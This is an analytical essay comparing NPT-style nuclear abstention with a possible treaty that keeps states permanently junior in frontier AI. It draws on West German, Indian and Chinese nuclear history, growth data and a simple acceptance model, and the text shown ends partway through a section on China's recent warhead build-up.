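# Why permanent junior status in general-purpose AI may cost more than forgoing nuclear weapons

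## The claim and how to test it

General-purpose AI means systems that can do many kinds of work across the economy, government and the armed forces. Frontier AI means the most capable of these systems at a given time. In late 2026, the companies building frontier AI come from two countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States lead, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Xiaomi are some way behind. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) already named the United States and China as the frontrunners, with the European Union behind them and Russia further back. Most other states, including rich ones, have no frontier developer and use, buy or copy what the leaders make.

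A state has junior status if it may use or copy other countries' AI but is lastingly forbidden or unable to match the leaders. Whether the obstacle is a rule or a lack of means makes a large difference.

The best-known precedent for a rule limiting which states may develop frontier AI is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, while five states kept theirs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and adaptations of the NPT are among the ideas they discuss. In an NPT-style AI bargain, some states would forgo frontier development in return for access, security or restraint by the leaders. Many countries without nuclear weapons still grew rich. The claim here is that countries without frontier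 AI would do much worse, because they could become weak economically, militarily and politically at the same time, and those weaknesses could then grow.

### The argument in five steps

1. States that gave up nuclear weapons kept their economic growth.
2. Nuclear weapons have saturating returns. A small arsenal that can survive an attack gives most of the security that a large one gives, so extra warheads add less and less.
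3. States that abstained could change course later. They kept their scientists and reactors, and the treaty has a way out.
4. General-purpose AI is different in each respect. It bears directly on growth, its returns may compound (each gain makes the next one larger or faster), and a state that stops competing may find no way back in.
5. So permanent junior status in AI costs a state more than going without nuclear weapons.

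The claims about nuclear history can be checked, and the possibility of changing course has decent support. In the magazine Asterisk, the nuclear security specialist Carl Robichaud recalls that President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states could have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Nine have the bomb today. About two dozen keep some nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly, as a hedge. Robichaud thinks most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb. Alliance guarantees reduced the benefits, export controls and the threat of sanctions or attack added to the drawbacks, and a norm against acquiring the weapons gradually developed. If he is right, states gave up little by abstaining partly because allies protected them, a condition the first premise leaves out.

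The premise about AI is much less secure. McNamara also contrasts nuclear weapons, which belong to military security, with AI, which reaches into every part of society. He reports a belief among political leaders that powers which lag in AI will lose their standing. Hatz finds the contrast between a narrow weapon and a general-purpose technology throughout the literature, usually as an objection to borrowing nuclear institutions. But McNamara adds that many AI technologies are easy to replicate once somebody has paid for the innovation, which he considers good news for the poorest regions. If copying stays cheap, a junior state gets most of the economic value, late and at a discount. The argument then depends on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and cheap or open alternatives. McNamara doesn't measure this premium, and evidence is needed to tell whether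 it is wide enough to leave importing countries permanently on the periphery.

### What the treaty exchanges

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state, in Article IX, as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. India exploded a device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Changing the date would take an amendment, which any of the five could block because Article VIII requires the vote of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

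| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons or help other states make them | Undertake not to receive or make nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them |
| III | Have no duty to admit inspectors | Accept safeguards, including inspections, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all their peaceful nuclear activities |
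| IV | Keep the right to civil nuclear energy; should help others develop it if able | Keep the same right and may share in equipment, materials and information |
| VI | Undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Give the same undertaking |

These obligations are not equally enforceable. Inspectors can look for diverted plutonium, but they can't verify that a state is negotiating in good faith, as Article VI requires, and the article sets no deadline. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents, traces the article to Mexico and other non-aligned governments, which pressed for it after Washington and Moscow had circulated a draft without it. The collection also cites the journalist Fred Kaplan, who found it amazing that anyone ever took the article seriously.

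The negotiating states also disagreed about how long the treaty should last. Washington wanted no time limit, while Italy, West Germany and others wanted a fixed term. They settled on 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide what came next. On 11 May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. The states that had forgone nuclear weapons therefore had 25 years to judge the arrangement before it became permanent.

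A party can also leave the treaty under Article X if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain the events, but it alone judges whether they justify leaving. Before the treaty opened for signature, a State Department analyst pointed out that a country could legally go most of the way to a weapon, a condition the analyst called "nuclear pregnancy", and then withdraw and finish the weapon. Only North Korea has used the clause, in 2003, according to *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* in the Russian magazine Профиль.

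### Who stayed out

The treaty has 191 parties, according to *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (Lederer, 2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

India publicly complained that the treaty was discriminatory. Husain (1968), in *NPT and Security Assurances*, an internal note of 11 April, listed the objections the government had been making: the treaty did not stop existing arsenals from growing, had no purposeful link to disarmament, would hamper civil nuclear energy in states without weapons, and put inspectors only in those states. Nine days later P. N. Haksar, an adviser to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, raised the same objections and added that China was hostile, had the bomb and would not be signing. Haksar (1968), in *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*,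 advised the delegation neither to overplay nor to underplay the Chinese threat, and not to mention Pakistan.

Gandhi was blunter in private. In December 1967 she told Canada's High Commissioner that, with China at her back and Pakistan on the sidelines, she had to keep open her option to produce nuclear weapons. He tried again to persuade her in April. The U.S. State Department's *NPT Canadians Continue Efforts to Enlist Indian Adherence* (1968), a cable from the embassy in New Delhi, reports that she saw no advantage to India in signing the treaty. She gave no credence to the security assurances on offer, because promises were too often broken. India was not yet using the option she wanted to keep. According to the same cable, an Indian official who had just looked into the country's atomic energy commission said in confidence that he had found no programme that could quickly turn to weapons,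 and nobody in authority there who was seriously interested in one.

The wording of the treaty may not have mattered much. IDSA's *NPT@50*, from a defence institute in New Delhi, argues that India decided to reject the treaty before the joint American and Soviet draft of March 1968 appeared, which is consistent with the December conversation. The scholar Vinod Kumar also doubts that discrimination was the primary reason. But there is some evidence that the terms did matter. Vikram Sarabhai, who ran the atomic energy commission and opposed an explosives programme, told an American official in April 1968 what would win his support. His conditions included a freeze on the superpowers' own nuclear posture, in effect a symmetric limit, and stronger guarantees for states without weapons. Washington was not willing to go that far.

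Pakistan was willing to sign the treaty if India did. Geronik (2018) describes a private, unwritten understanding reached in 1969 between Israel's Prime Minister Golda Meir and President Nixon. Israel would stay vague about its nuclear status and would not test, and the United States would not press it to join the treaty. According to a separate National Security Archive collection, Israel's ambassador cited Meir's conversation with Nixon when he told Henry Kissinger in February 1970 that Israel had no intention of signing.

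Resentment of rank does not distinguish these three from other states. American intelligence reported strong unhappiness in Italy over the "second-class status" of non-nuclear states, and Italy joined anyway. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, objected to giving up the nuclear option for 25 years when he could not know how his region would develop. Australia signed in 1970 and ratified in 1973, after a change of government. Whether a state faced a threat that its allies would not cover is a better test. India had no ally's nuclear guarantee against China, whereas Italy was protected by NATO.

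### The acceptance test

Each of these governments was making a version of the same calculation. A state accepts a bargain if joining is worth at least as much as staying out. The value of joining is the promised benefits multiplied by the chance that the other side delivers them, plus any reduction in shared risk, plus the value of the exit option, meaning the state's practical ability to leave and recover what it gave up.

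Gandhi balked because delivery seemed unlikely, and even generous assurances are worth almost nothing to a leader who puts their probability near zero. Lawmakers in Iran, which is still a party to the NPT, have recently made a similar complaint. *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, published in late 2026 by the Tehran Times, a newspaper close to the state, quotes members of parliament who say that Iran never received the civil nuclear benefits due to it under Article IV and that accepting inspections did nothing to protect its facilities from attack. The article is one-sided, and Robichaud notes that Iran was itself caught running a secret weapons programme. Still, a bargain can lose value long after it is signed if a member stops believing that the other side will deliver.

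A state that doesn't sign still benefits from the lower shared risk if everyone else does, so only the part of the reduction that depends on its own signature should count as a benefit of signing. For Pakistan that part was tiny while India stayed out. The Canadians made the reverse argument in New Delhi, saying that the treaty could work only if all potential nuclear powers joined.

Canada's memorandum to Gandhi also pointed out that no state can foresee every threat to its security, and that the treaty's procedures for review and withdrawal allowed for this. But the withdrawal clause is useful only if a state can rebuild its weapons capability in time. Three months' notice is plenty for a country that has kept a stock of plutonium and a trained weapons team, but not much use if it has let both go.

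Outsiders can also lower the value of staying out. The High Commissioner warned Gandhi that Canada's parliament would probably demand a review of economic aid and nuclear cooperation if India refused to join. In contrast, the 1969 understanding removed most of the pressure on Israel.

### Being junior and signing are different costs

A state could sensibly sign a treaty that imposes junior status in AI even if that status brought it heavy losses. A small invented example shows why.

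Suppose a place at the frontier is worth 100 to a state and junior status is worth 40, so a junior state gives up 60. Now suppose a treaty promises its junior members extra benefits worth 20, with an even chance of delivery, which gives them an expected value of 10. Lower shared risk is worth 5 and the option to exit is worth 1. For simplicity, assume that competing has no downside and outsiders face no penalty. Signing is then worth 40 + 10 + 5 + 1 = 56.

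| | State with no chance of reaching the frontier | State with an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying out | 40 | 70 |
| Value of signing | 56 | 56 |
| Cost of being junior | 60 | 60 |
| Value of the chance it gives up by signing | 0 | 30 |

The state with no chance should sign. It may bitterly resent the loss of 60, but it bears that loss whether or not it signs, and the treaty gives it some benefit. The state with an even chance should refuse, because it would give up a prospect worth 30 for a package worth 16. Even if the benefits were certain to arrive, the package would be worth only 26.

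In general, write *q* for the state's chance of reaching the frontier, *F* for the value of being there and *J* for the value of being junior. Let *B* be the promised benefits, *p* the chance of delivery, *R* the reduction in risk and *X* the exit option. The state signs if

*pB + R + X ≥ q(F − J)*

The cost of junior status is the term *F − J*, and it affects the decision only after multiplication by *q*. In the example the balance tips at a chance of about 27 per cent. If compounding returns raise the value of the frontier from 100 to 300 and leave everything else alone, it tips at about 6 per cent. That is the real force of the argument about compounding. A bigger prize makes no difference to a state that cannot win it, but it gives even long shots a reason to refuse. (It may also raise the shared risk of a race, which would push the other way.)

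In 1946 the Soviet Union had a very good chance of building a bomb. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, would have stopped its bomb programme. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Outsiders also judged the Soviet Union's chances poorly. An American intelligence report of 1949 put the most likely date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953, and the first test came within months of the report. The calculation depends on the state's own estimate of its chances, and governments may well be more hopeful about their own laboratories than foreign analysts are.

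On these terms a frontier ban looks harder for China to accept than for a middle power, a state with real economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier developer of its own. But middle powers might also refuse, for two reasons. First, the example assumes that a signatory keeps the full 40 of ordinary junior status, and an AI treaty that restricted copying or home-grown smaller models could reduce that value. Australian officials had a similar fear in 1968, that the NPT would freeze their civil nuclear industry in a primitive state. If the treaty cut the 40 to 20, signing would be worth 36, and even the state with no chance of reaching the frontier would stay out. Second, Gorton's concern applies here too, because *q* has to cover the whole life of the treaty, and a country with no prospect of reaching the frontier this decade may have one in the next.

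## West Germany: what giving up nuclear weapons cost an industrial economy

West Germany had a real civil nuclear industry, whereas the one Australian officials were worrying about barely existed. In 1967 many West German politicians, scientists and manufacturers thought the NPT would hold their industry back permanently. The West German dispute over the treaty is the closest precedent for the present worry about AI. The country had already promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons. The editors who introduced Huemer's *Zur Strategie der Kriegsverhinderung* (1967), an essay on the treaty, gave that promise as the reason the West German debate had turned to technical progress.

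### A treaty agreed without Bonn

For years the United States had held out the prospect of a jointly owned NATO nuclear fleet, the Multilateral Force, in which West Germany would have a share. Chancellor Ludwig Erhard arrived in Washington on 24 September 1966 to argue for it a last time. According to Kuentzel's *Bonn und die Bombe* (2014), the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed that same day on the outline of a treaty that would rule the fleet out. Erhard's coalition broke up five weeks later. His successor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, led a grand coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD). His government received the wording of the treaty's main articles in December, after the United States and the Soviet Union had settled them.

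Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor, by then long retired, called the draft treaty a Morgenthau Plan squared, after the American proposal of 1944 to strip Germany of its heavy industry. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany’s new old nuclear dilemma*, he had long feared that without nuclear arms his country would sink to a "discriminated third-rate power". Franz Josef Strauß, the finance minister and leader of the CSU, had been talking of a "military Versailles" since 1965. In a personal letter of 15 February 1967 (*Letter, Minister Franz J. Strauß to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*), he described the treaty as the work of a "super-cartel of the world powers" and promised to fight it in public if necessary. He also passed on an allegation that Washington was threatening to withdraw enriched nuclear fuel if Bonn refused to sign.

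### What industry thought it would lose

*Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967), written two weeks later by the State Department's head of intelligence, identifies three economic objections.

The main objection was that countries that built bombs would learn things that also improved their civil reactors, and countries that didn't would fall steadily behind. Willy Brandt, the SPD foreign minister, told parliament that the treaty must not widen the existing technological gap. The president of the Federation of German Industry shared the concern, as did the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who told CDU members of parliament that the draft treaty would harm industry and research.

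Critics also expected inspectors from communist countries to steal industrial secrets, and some thought the Soviet Union would obstruct civil projects by claiming they were secretly military.

West Germany's survival as an industrial state seemed to depend on nuclear technology. Kuentzel collects forecasts from the period that nuclear power would supply 35 to 40 per cent of the country's electricity by 1980 and that nuclear exports would be worth more than 200 billion marks by 1990. Forecasters also expected fast breeders, reactors that produce more fuel than they burn, to deliver very cheap electricity in the 1970s. The government nearly doubled its nuclear spending under the programme it adopted in 1967, even though so many coal mines closed that year that an energy shortage was hard to imagine.

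Hughes thought the economic objections did not reach the main grievance, which was about rank, especially the idea of standing forever below Britain and France. Malin (1967), *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, a background paper for President Johnson's trip to Germany that April, likewise traced German problems with the treaty to an unspoken reluctance to give up access to nuclear arms permanently while Moscow still blocked reunification. Hughes and Malin were both American officials who wanted the treaty, so they had some reason to discount economic complaints about it. But they probably had a point, since Strauß was not much worried about reactor exports.

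Brandt is better evidence that the economic fear was genuine. He supported the treaty in principle, and he had raised the danger to industry as early as August 1965, before most of the country was paying attention. The nuclear industry was less alarmed than its defenders. Kuentzel reports that its spokesmen soon began pushing back against the "hysteria" of the treaty's opponents. They wanted to sell reactors abroad as ordinary products, without political trouble.

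### The answers Bonn received

In February 1967, Karl Wirtz, a German reactor expert, answered the spin-off argument by telling a group of ministers that missing out on weapons work would not damage civil research. Most of them were reportedly relieved. Johnson also recommended that the treaty promise all its members the full benefits of peaceful nuclear technology.

Negotiators then changed the text. Malin attaches a redraft from April 1967 and notes that most of the recent changes came directly from German requests. The redraft moved the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes from the preamble into the body of the treaty, where it eventually became Article IV. A new sentence required inspectors to avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development. The redraft also encouraged inspection by instruments at a few strategic points, which would give inspectors less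 reason to move around a factory.

The argument over who would inspect was harder to settle. West Germany belonged to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which already ran its own inspections. Bonn wanted to keep Euratom's inspectors in its plants, with the IAEA only checking that their system worked. An early April draft allowed this, but if the two agencies failed to agree on the checks within three years, the IAEA's own safeguards would apply automatically. On 19 April the West Germans proposed a replacement that kept the three-year deadline but dropped the automatic takeover. The United States agreed the next day. The two agencies and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons signed an agreement in 1973.

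None of this resolved the complaint about rank, and the American guarantee resolved it only in part. The United States kept so many nuclear weapons in West Germany that its ambassador, George McGhee, called the country "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world", according to declassified files quoted by the National Security Archive. But Washington controlled the warheads. Bonn also paid for its protection through large purchases and transfers that offset the cost of American troops. Erhard's failure to get these payments reduced had helped end his chancellorship.

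### Why West Germany signed

Few people in Bonn liked the resulting treaty. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* quotes an American diplomat who counted 50 or 60 top politicians and officials and found "not one who supports the NPT". Kiesinger was still objecting in January 1969. *Staatssekretär Duckwitz an die Botschaft in Washington* (1969) relays his complaint that Moscow was demanding West Germany's signature while claiming a right to intervene there under an outdated clause of the UN Charter.

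West Germany signed the treaty because refusing looked worse. In 1968 the chancellor had asked the Foreign Office what would happen if the country stayed out, and the diplomats disagreed. The disarmament commissioner, Swidbert Schnippenkötter, expected little objective harm. Hauber (1968), in *Note requested by the Federal Chancellor*, expected a good deal, and saw an economic reason to sign. West Germany imported its fissile material, mostly from countries that meant to join the treaty. Members could supply a non-nuclear state only under the treaty's safeguards, and they would probably consider Euratom's inspections insufficient on their own. Refusing to sign could therefore cut off the industry's fuel supply. Hauber worried less about losing spin-off, since scientific knowledge was freely available and companies traded valuable methods with one another.

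He also thought that refusing to sign would narrow West Germany's room for manoeuvre in nuclear matters, because it would still be bound by its 1954 promise, which its allies would enforce more strictly. In the acceptance test, the country's chance *q* of getting the bomb was close to zero whether or not it signed, and staying out would have worsened its junior status. In *Letter, Minister Willy Brandt to Chancellor Kurt G. Kiesinger*, Brandt also argued that the world would forgive hesitation by India, Japan or Sweden, but that German hesitation would revive old mistrust.

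Brandt became chancellor after the election of September 1969, and his government signed the treaty on 28 November. West Germany ratified it in 1975. By then the country was well placed to build nuclear weapons if it left the treaty. According to an American estimate from 1966, it could already have produced enough fissile material for a weapon within two years. Catherine Kelleher, an American researcher who interviewed the West German nuclear elite around the same time, found sympathy for going further, so that the country could switch to military plutonium production within a month or even a week. The treaty still allowed most of the machinery that such a programme would need.

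### Did the industry fall behind?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop West Germany from exporting nuclear technology. In June 1975, weeks after ratifying it, West Germany agreed to sell Brazil a series of reactors together with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Washington protested that German companies were exporting too much.

The grand forecasts failed. Nuclear power supplied far less than 35 per cent of West German electricity in 1980, and the fast breeder at Kalkar, finished in 1985, never went into operation. Local protests, court cases, rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand explain these failures much better than inspections do. Britain and France had the bomb and its supposed spin-off, but their breeder programmes also disappointed.

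Serious people in 1967 wrongly believed that an industrial country would decline without a leading position in reactors, which is a reason to be a little wary of present forecasts about AI. But reactors produce electricity, which a country can also get from coal or gas. The only substitute for AI that could do most kinds of work would be people.

More importantly, the two bargains take away different things. West Germany gave up nuclear weapons but kept its nuclear industry. It insisted on that separation, and the negotiators could write it down because a reactor and a warhead are different objects, even if the same plutonium can serve both. A treaty that stopped a country from developing frontier AI would restrict the economic technology itself. West Germany was a worried industrial state that accepted a junior military rank after obtaining terms that protected its economy, so its experience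 can't show that an AI treaty would do little economic harm.

### Growth with and without the bomb

The broader record supports the same conclusion. The table's figures all come from Angus Maddison's *Historical Statistics of the World Economy* (2010), which ends in 2008. The table starts in 1973, the last year before the oil shock hurt economies. The figures are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for inflation and for price differences between countries, and are rounded to the nearest 50.

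| Country | Nuclear weapons | GDP per head, 1973 | GDP per head, 2008 | 2008 as a multiple of 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (East and West) | None of its own | 11,950 | 20,800 | 1.7 |
| Japan | None | 11,450 | 22,800 | 2.0 |
| South Korea | None | 2,800 | 19,600 | 7.0 |
| Canada | None of its own | 13,850 | 25,250 | 1.8 |
| Sweden | None | 13,500 | 24,400 | 1.8 |
| Britain | Since 1952 | 12,000 | 23,750 | 2.0 |
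| France | Since 1960 | 12,800 | 22,200 | 1.7 |
| India | First test 1974 | 850 | 3,000 | 3.5 |
| Pakistan | First tests 1998 | 950 | 2,250 | 2.4 |

Among the six countries that were already rich, growth was unrelated to nuclear status. Germany grew about as fast as France, and Japan about as fast as Britain. South Korea went from poor to rich without nuclear weapons.

Abstention may still have cost Germany some growth, but too little to show in the table. Those six economies grew by roughly 1.6 to 2 per cent a year, and a loss of a tenth of a percentage point annually would have left Germany about 3.5 per cent poorer by the end of the period. Catch-up growth also distorts the comparison. South Korea and India grew quickly partly because they started far behind and could adopt methods that already existed elsewhere. India and Pakistan were poor long before they tested nuclear weapons.

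The table also can't show how these countries would have done without American protection. Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada all had it, and it spared them part of the cost of defending themselves alone. Sweden is a partial exception, since it was neutral and had no formal guarantee. But it kept the option of building nuclear weapons open for longer than its reputation suggests. Kuentzel notes that it continued weapons research in secret until 1972, under the label of protection against nuclear attack.

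Hauber warned in the note that West Germany could be accused of wrecking the common European market in nuclear goods if it refused to sign. Access to markets was also part of what abstaining states received in return, so their growth partly reflects that benefit as well as what they gave up.

Selection is also a problem, because countries that expected to do well without nuclear weapons were more likely to give them up. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Sonali Singh and Christopher Way used statistical models to study which states explored, pursued or acquired the bomb. They linked proliferation to external threats, the lack of a great-power guarantee and weak integration with the world economy. A trading country with a strong ally was therefore more likely both to abstain and to prosper. Singh and Way explain who seeks the bomb rather than how abstention affects growth,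 but their result is a good reason not to infer that effect from a table of averages.

Abstaining also saved West Germany money. *Atomic Audit* (Schwartz et al., 1998) estimates that the United States spent about 5.5 trillion dollars on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 prices, or nearly 100 billion a year. That covers a superpower's bombers, missiles and submarines, far more than West Germany would ever have needed. But even a small arsenal that could survive an attack would have cost money every year, with little obvious benefit to the rest of the economy.

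The table can support a modest version of the report's first premise, that a country could stay or become rich without nuclear weapons if it kept its trade and had tolerable security. That is enough to refute Strauß's fear, but the table doesn't show how much giving up nuclear weapons cost.

### The fuel weapon

One economic cost did appear, and it resembled the threat Strauß had mentioned in 1967. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, and at the start of the 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission supplied nearly all of it outside the communist bloc. In mid-1974 the commission stopped signing new long-term contracts because existing orders had filled its plants, and it offered some foreign customers only conditional contracts. This had little to do with non-proliferation, but a country that had planned its energy supply around American fuel was still in trouble, and Article IV gave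 it no right to delivery.

Politics made supplies even less certain. Asterisk recounts that exporters of nuclear equipment tightened their rules after India's 1974 explosion, so the terms of access changed after importers had signed. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made exports to non-nuclear states conditional on international safeguards over all their nuclear activities. It also required the president to renegotiate existing agreements to give the United States more control over what customers did with the fuel. West Germany already accepted full safeguards, but it was still affected because Euratom at first declined to reopen its agreement, and Washington held up exports to the whole community until it agreed to talks. After that, presidents exempted Euratom year after year. The interruption was minor for a close ally, but it showed that even faithful members of the treaty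 depended on decisions in Congress.

India fared worse. General Electric had built two reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, and the United States had agreed in 1963 to supply their enriched fuel for 30 years. The 1978 act required safeguards on all of India's nuclear plants, and India refused them. In 1980 the American nuclear regulator rejected the next shipments. President Carter overruled it, and the Senate let his decision stand by two votes. The dispute lasted until 1982, when the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

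India was outside the NPT, so its trouble at Tarapur can't be counted as a result of giving up nuclear weapons. India suffered because it relied on a single foreign supplier whose laws could change, and its nuclear explosion gave that supplier a reason to change them. A country that rents its AI from abroad runs the same kind of risk, as the suspension of foreign access to two American models in June 2026 suggests.

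West Germany could reduce its dependence on American enriched uranium by becoming a supplier itself. In March 1970, a few months after signing the NPT, it agreed with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium jointly in gas centrifuges, and their company, Urenco, was producing commercially by the end of the decade. The NPT allowed this as long as inspectors could check the plants. France organised a rival consortium and the Soviet Union also sold enrichment to Western customers, so within about ten years the United States had lost its near-monopoly. An AI treaty that banned frontier development would close off the equivalent remedy, because a junior state could not lawfully develop frontier AI itself and could only look for another supplier.

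## China's small arsenal: how many nuclear weapons were enough

Unlike West Germany, China built nuclear weapons. It then expanded its arsenal slowly for about thirty years, even though it had two much stronger enemies and enough fissile material to build more. That restraint is good historical support for the claim that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country has enough. But China has roughly tripled its stockpile since about 2020, which looks like evidence against that claim.

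China tested its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) presented the test as a way to oppose American "nuclear blackmail". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recounts that Beijing also promised never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances, and proposed a complete ban on them. President Johnson told Americans the same day that the test's military significance "should not be overestimated" (*Statement by the President on the First Chinese Nuclear Device*, 1964).

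### Why Mao and Deng wanted only a few

Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, cite estimates that China had about 75 warheads a decade after its first nuclear test and perhaps 150 in 1985. By then, the American and Soviet arsenals were more than fifty times larger. China had no missiles that could reach Washington or Moscow until the early 1980s, and by the early 1990s it reportedly had only four, all in fixed silos.

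Mao Zedong wanted the bomb so that stronger countries could not bully China, but he saw little use for a large number. "What would we do with so many? To have a few is just fine," he told the American journalist Edgar Snow a few months after the first test. Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, reasoned the same way. In 1978 he told Chile's foreign minister that China would stop developing more weapons once it had the power to strike back. In 1983 he told Canada's prime minister that if the superpowers tried to destroy China, they would suffer some retaliation themselves, so even a few weapons were a restraint.

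Most scholars call China's nuclear strategy minimum deterrence, which means relying on a small nuclear force that could survive an attack and retaliate. Fravel and Medeiros prefer "assured retaliation". Mao and Deng wanted to be able to retaliate, but there is no sign that either worked out what that would require.

Part of the reason is that hardly anyone in China could study how many weapons were enough. The Cultural Revolution paralysed military research from 1966, secrecy stifled discussion, and nobody could question Mao's views. The army probably made its first systematic study of how to use nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s, twenty years after the test. A government that had never examined the question could have been wrong about how few weapons were enough, so the small arsenal is weaker evidence than it first appears that extra weapons add little beyond a small number. Still, Fravel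 and Medeiros found much the same beliefs among Chinese leaders in the 1990s and 2000s, when strategists had more freedom to study the question.

### The arithmetic of survival

A simple formula shows why a few weapons might be enough. Suppose a country has *n* weapons and each has the same probability *s* of surviving a surprise attack, regardless of what happens to the others. The attacker destroys all of them with probability (1 − *s*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one survives is

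*P = 1 − (1 − s)^n*

If each weapon has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving, 20 weapons give about an 88 per cent chance that at least one survives. With 50 weapons the chance is 99.5 per cent, and with 100 it is over 99.99 per cent. One more weapon adds *s*(1 − *s*)^*n* to this chance, where *s* is each weapon's chance of surviving and *n* is the number already held, so the gain shrinks as *n* grows. The 21st weapon adds about 1.2 percentage points, and the 101st adds less than a thousandth of a point.

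Hiding weapons works better than building more. To have a 99 per cent chance that at least one weapon survives an attack, a country needs 44 weapons if each has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, but only seven if each has a 50 per cent chance. If better surveillance cuts each weapon's chance to 1 per cent, the country needs 459.

The formula assumes that each weapon survives or is destroyed independently of the others, and that every surviving weapon reaches its target. Real forces meet neither assumption. The table relaxes each in turn, keeping *s* at 10 per cent.

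| Weapons before the attack | At least one survives | At least one gets through, if defences stop half the survivors at random | At least one gets through, if interceptors reliably stop the first four | At least one is usable, if there is a 20% chance that a single failure disables the whole force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 4% | 70% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 92% | 57% | 80% |
| 100 | Over 99.99% | 99.4% | 98% | 80% |

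Independence is the more important assumption, because no number of extra weapons can compensate for a shared weakness. China's forces had several such weaknesses. They relied mainly on radio links that a first strike could have knocked out, according to Fravel and Medeiros. Wu (2013) adds in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that China's mobile missiles could fire only from sites surveyed in advance, and that an attacker could trap them underground by destroying the tunnel entrances. If all the missiles in a tunnel survive or fail together, a hundred missiles in ten tunnels are little better than ten missiles. If each tunnel has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one missile survives falls to 65 per cent.

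Missile defence raises the number of weapons a country needs. If it stops half of the surviving weapons at random, the country needs about twice as many for the same assurance. Against a fixed stock of reliable interceptors, the first few dozen weapons add very little assurance, and each further weapon adds more until returns level off. At a 10 per cent survival rate, the country needs about ten more weapons to offset each extra interceptor. A rival can therefore keep raising the number of weapons at which returns level off by adding interceptors.

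### When other countries began to believe in it

All these figures are based on the assumption that one surviving weapon is enough, which is a judgement about politics. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, thought a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians. Wu, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, looked for the equivalent threshold in China's history by asking when leaders on each side came to believe that a first strike might leave China able to retaliate.

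China's first few nuclear weapons did not create enough doubt. During the 1969 border conflict, Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear attack on China, and a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. China then had two nuclear bombers and a few missiles that were easy to destroy before launch. Most of its leaders left Beijing, and the armed forces went on alert. When Premier Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart that September, he promised that China would resist to the end but did not mention nuclear retaliation. Wu thinks Moscow held back because it feared an endless guerrilla war. Mao had reportedly told the French writer André Malraux that with six atomic bombs nobody could bomb his cities, but the crisis suggests he was too optimistic.

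By 1974 China had about 25 DF-3s, mobile missiles that took some four hours to prepare for launch. American intelligence now credited China with "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability" against the Soviet Union. Wu has no internal Soviet estimate from the period, but a Russian military specialist later said that a substantial Chinese force had emerged by 1974.

Chinese leaders doubted their nuclear deterrent for about ten years after their adversaries began to believe in it. Few Chinese missile regiments could launch a missile without help from outside technicians. The leaders gained confidence only in the mid-1980s, when the force could operate independently and had about 120 missiles.

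*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) models nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010, and finds that Chinese retaliation was far from assured in any of them. Wu infers that China needed very little certainty of retaliation to feel safe. But China may have avoided attack in those years for reasons unrelated to its missiles, including much better relations with Washington. The history therefore supports the view that a few dozen hidden, mobile weapons were enough to make foreign governments doubt they could escape retaliation, but it can't prove that this doubt prevented a war.

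### The build-up since 2020

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China now has about 620 warheads. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. China has also built about 350 new missile silos, most of them in three desert fields. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although it no longer repeats its earlier projection of about 1,500 by 2035.

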